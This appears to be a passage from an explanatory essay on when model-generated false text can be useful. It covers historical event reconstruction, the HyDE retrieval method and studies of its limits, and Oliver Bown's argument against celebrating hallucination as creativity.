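The average scores give little support to Sui and colleagues' conclusion that prompts steering models towards hallucination reliably improve performance. Three of the additions to the prompt raised the average by less than two points, and the most explicit one, which Li and colleagues had used to write HaluEval's false answers, lowered every model's score.

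That drop is expected, because guesses score higher the more they resemble what really happened. A model with a perfect score would have got the gist of every event right. So the experiment measures how well models guess the truth from limited evidence. It shows that they can often propose a good candidate for a missing event, but it doesn't show whether their wrong candidates would help a historian.

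Models reconstructed 44.8% of events about a person's jobs and positions but only 24.9% of those about beliefs and opinions, which leave fewer traces in the surrounding events. Asking several models would not always help, since at least 15 models missed the same 38.5% of events.

Real gaps may be even harder than those in the test, because every hidden event in the test came from a surviving document, and unrecorded events may differ from recorded ones. The test also gave the models the location and date of each gap. The researchers leave the harder problem of finding unknown gaps to future work.

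They say reconstructions should stay within the evidence, offer several possibilities instead of a single truth, and assist human scholars. The researchers call the work preliminary, note that it covers one language and one cultural tradition, and want future systems to track the origin of each claim. Their own experiment did not meet all of these conditions. In the basic prompt, they asked for "the exact missing event summary" with no commentary, so a model was not allowed to offer alternatives or mark its answer as speculation. A tool for historians would have to do both.

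### How an invented passage can find a real one

*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a search method called HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings. Searching by meaning involves converting each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar vectors. But a short question may not look much like the passage that answers it. Developers can train a program to match the two, but this usually takes many examples of questions paired with relevant documents. HyDE avoids the need for these examples by comparing documents with documents.

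Suppose someone asks when a particular bridge opened:

1. The system instructs a language model to write a passage that answers the question. The model writes that the bridge opened to traffic in 1934 after four years of construction. The year is wrong.
2. A second program, the encoder, converts this passage into a vector.
3. The system can repeat these steps to get several passages, then average their vectors with that of the question.
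4. It compares the average with the stored vectors of real documents and retrieves the closest ones.
5. The user, or a model that writes the final answer, receives a real article about the bridge, which gives the year as 1932.

If *f* is the encoder, *q* the question and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ the invented passages, the search vector is

(*f*(*d*₁) + … + *f*(*d*ₙ) + *f*(*q*)) / (*n* + 1).

The wrong year does little harm because the passage still resembles an article about the opening of that bridge. A vector is a compressed version of a text, and Gao and colleagues expect the compression to filter out false details. Averaging over several passages should help too, since details that a model guesses tend to vary between them.

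On a set of web searches from 2019, the encoder alone scored 44.5 out of 100 on NDCG@10, which measures how highly a search ranks relevant documents in its first ten results. A standard keyword search scored 50.6, and HyDE with a version of GPT-3 scored 61.3. HyDE with a much smaller language model scored 48.9, so the quality of the invented passage matters.

HyDE can also help in a working product. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a production system, the average relevance score of answers to 500 real user queries rose from 4.09 with plain semantic search to 4.34 with HyDE. The faithfulness score was 4.85 with both methods, so the invented passages do not seem to have made the final answers less faithful.

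### When an invented passage misleads the search

A passage with a wrong date is usually still about the right subject. But if the model confuses one subject with another, such as two bridges of the same name in different cities, its passage will resemble articles about the wrong one. The search will still return the documents closest to the passage, even if none of them answers the question.

*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) measures how a language model's missing knowledge affects Query2Doc, a related method that adds an invented passage to the question. The paper separates questions the model could answer from those it could not. The table shows the change in NDCG@10 when Llama 3 8B writes the passages.

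| Questions and search method | Model could not answer | Model could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, keyword search | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| Natural Questions, vector search | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| MS MARCO web queries, keyword search | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| MS MARCO web queries, vector search | −14.1 | −8.2 |

In the first row, generated passages improved the search almost as much when the model could not answer the query correctly as when it could, which is good evidence that a passage can be useful without a correct answer. In the other rows, passages from a model that could not answer correctly made the search worse. On MS MARCO, the passages made vector search worse even when the model could answer correctly. Abe and colleagues also found that generated additions to ambiguous queries helped find documents about the popular meanings but not the less popular ones.

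Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, question whether HyDE's passages are really hypothetical. They used HyDE to find evidence for checking claims, then tested whether each passage GPT-4o-mini wrote contained a sentence that followed from the real evidence. On FEVER, a set of claims about topics in Wikipedia, 83.5% of the passages contained such a sentence. For the claims with these passages, the first five search results contained 40.0% of the relevant evidence, compared with 23.4% for the other claims. Without HyDE, the first five results contained 26.8% across all claims.

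Yoon and colleagues suggest that HyDE may succeed largely because models reproduce facts from their training data, in which case it would help less with new or obscure topics. But their figures do not show that passages without a matching sentence made the search worse. The corresponding claims were probably harder, and might have scored below 26.8% without HyDE too. Such passages are also not necessarily false.

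HyDE's effect also depends on the rest of the search system. When Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) removed HyDE from two systems in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, NDCG@10 fell by 3.1 points in one and rose by 0.8 in the other. They suggest that HyDE needs a later step that reorders the results and filters out the effects of bad passages. But both systems included such a step, so its presence can't explain the difference.

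### Being wrong and being creative

Oliver Bown's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* is the most direct objection to praising false text. Bown, who studies creativity at the University of New South Wales, was responding to a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that hallucinations are good because GPT's strength is its creativity.

Bown describes creativity as a search for something whose form is not known in advance. The search requires a way to generate ideas and a way to evaluate them. In a brainstorming session, people generate ideas first and judge them later so that they don't dismiss a promising one too soon. A language model is a powerful generator of ideas and can also comment on them, but it does not share the user's goals, so the user has to make the final judgement.

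As an example of what happens otherwise, he describes a supermarket app that suggested recipes for the ingredients in a customer's basket. One recipe, an "aromatic water mix", would have produced chlorine gas. It was original, but nobody who knew chemistry had evaluated it before customers could see it.

Bown accepts that briefly suspending disbelief can help people be creative. But he argues that creativity doesn't require factual errors, because people can imagine freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact. This is a strong reply to Altman, and it also weakens Sui and colleagues' warning that removing false replies could remove valuable abilities.

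*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) tested several methods of reducing hallucination in language models. Some increased divergent creativity, the ability to produce many varied ideas, while others decreased it. The methods hardly affected convergent creativity, the ability to arrive at one good solution. Some methods may therefore make a model less imaginative, but reducing hallucination does not necessarily do so.

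### When such use is defensible

Using text that may be false is defensible if people know it may be false, nobody relies on its truth, and something other than the text checks the result. HyDE can meet all three conditions. The system uses the invented passage only to search for real documents, then discards it and draws the answer from those documents. If the system also gave the passage to the model that writes the answer, a wrong year in the passage could end up in the answer.

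The recipe app met none of these conditions. Customers had reason to assume that a supermarket's recipe was safe, and the app's cheerful description of the drink gave no hint of danger. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not have been enough, because customers would still have relied on the recipe and most could not have checked the chemistry.

Labels also have to stay with the text. A historian may know that a sentence is a model's reconstruction, but someone who copies it into an article or a database may omit the label. Invented references already spread this way through Google Scholar. An invented event in the life of a little-known person could be harder to remove, because few other sources would contradict it.

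The check must also be independent of the model that wrote the text. A second model may have learned the same mistake, and a good fit with the rest of a timeline shows only that an event is plausible. A historian could use a reconstruction to guide a search, much as HyDE uses an invented passage. If a model suggests that someone worked for a certain newspaper, the historian can search the newspaper's records for the name. If no records survive, the suggestion remains a conjecture.
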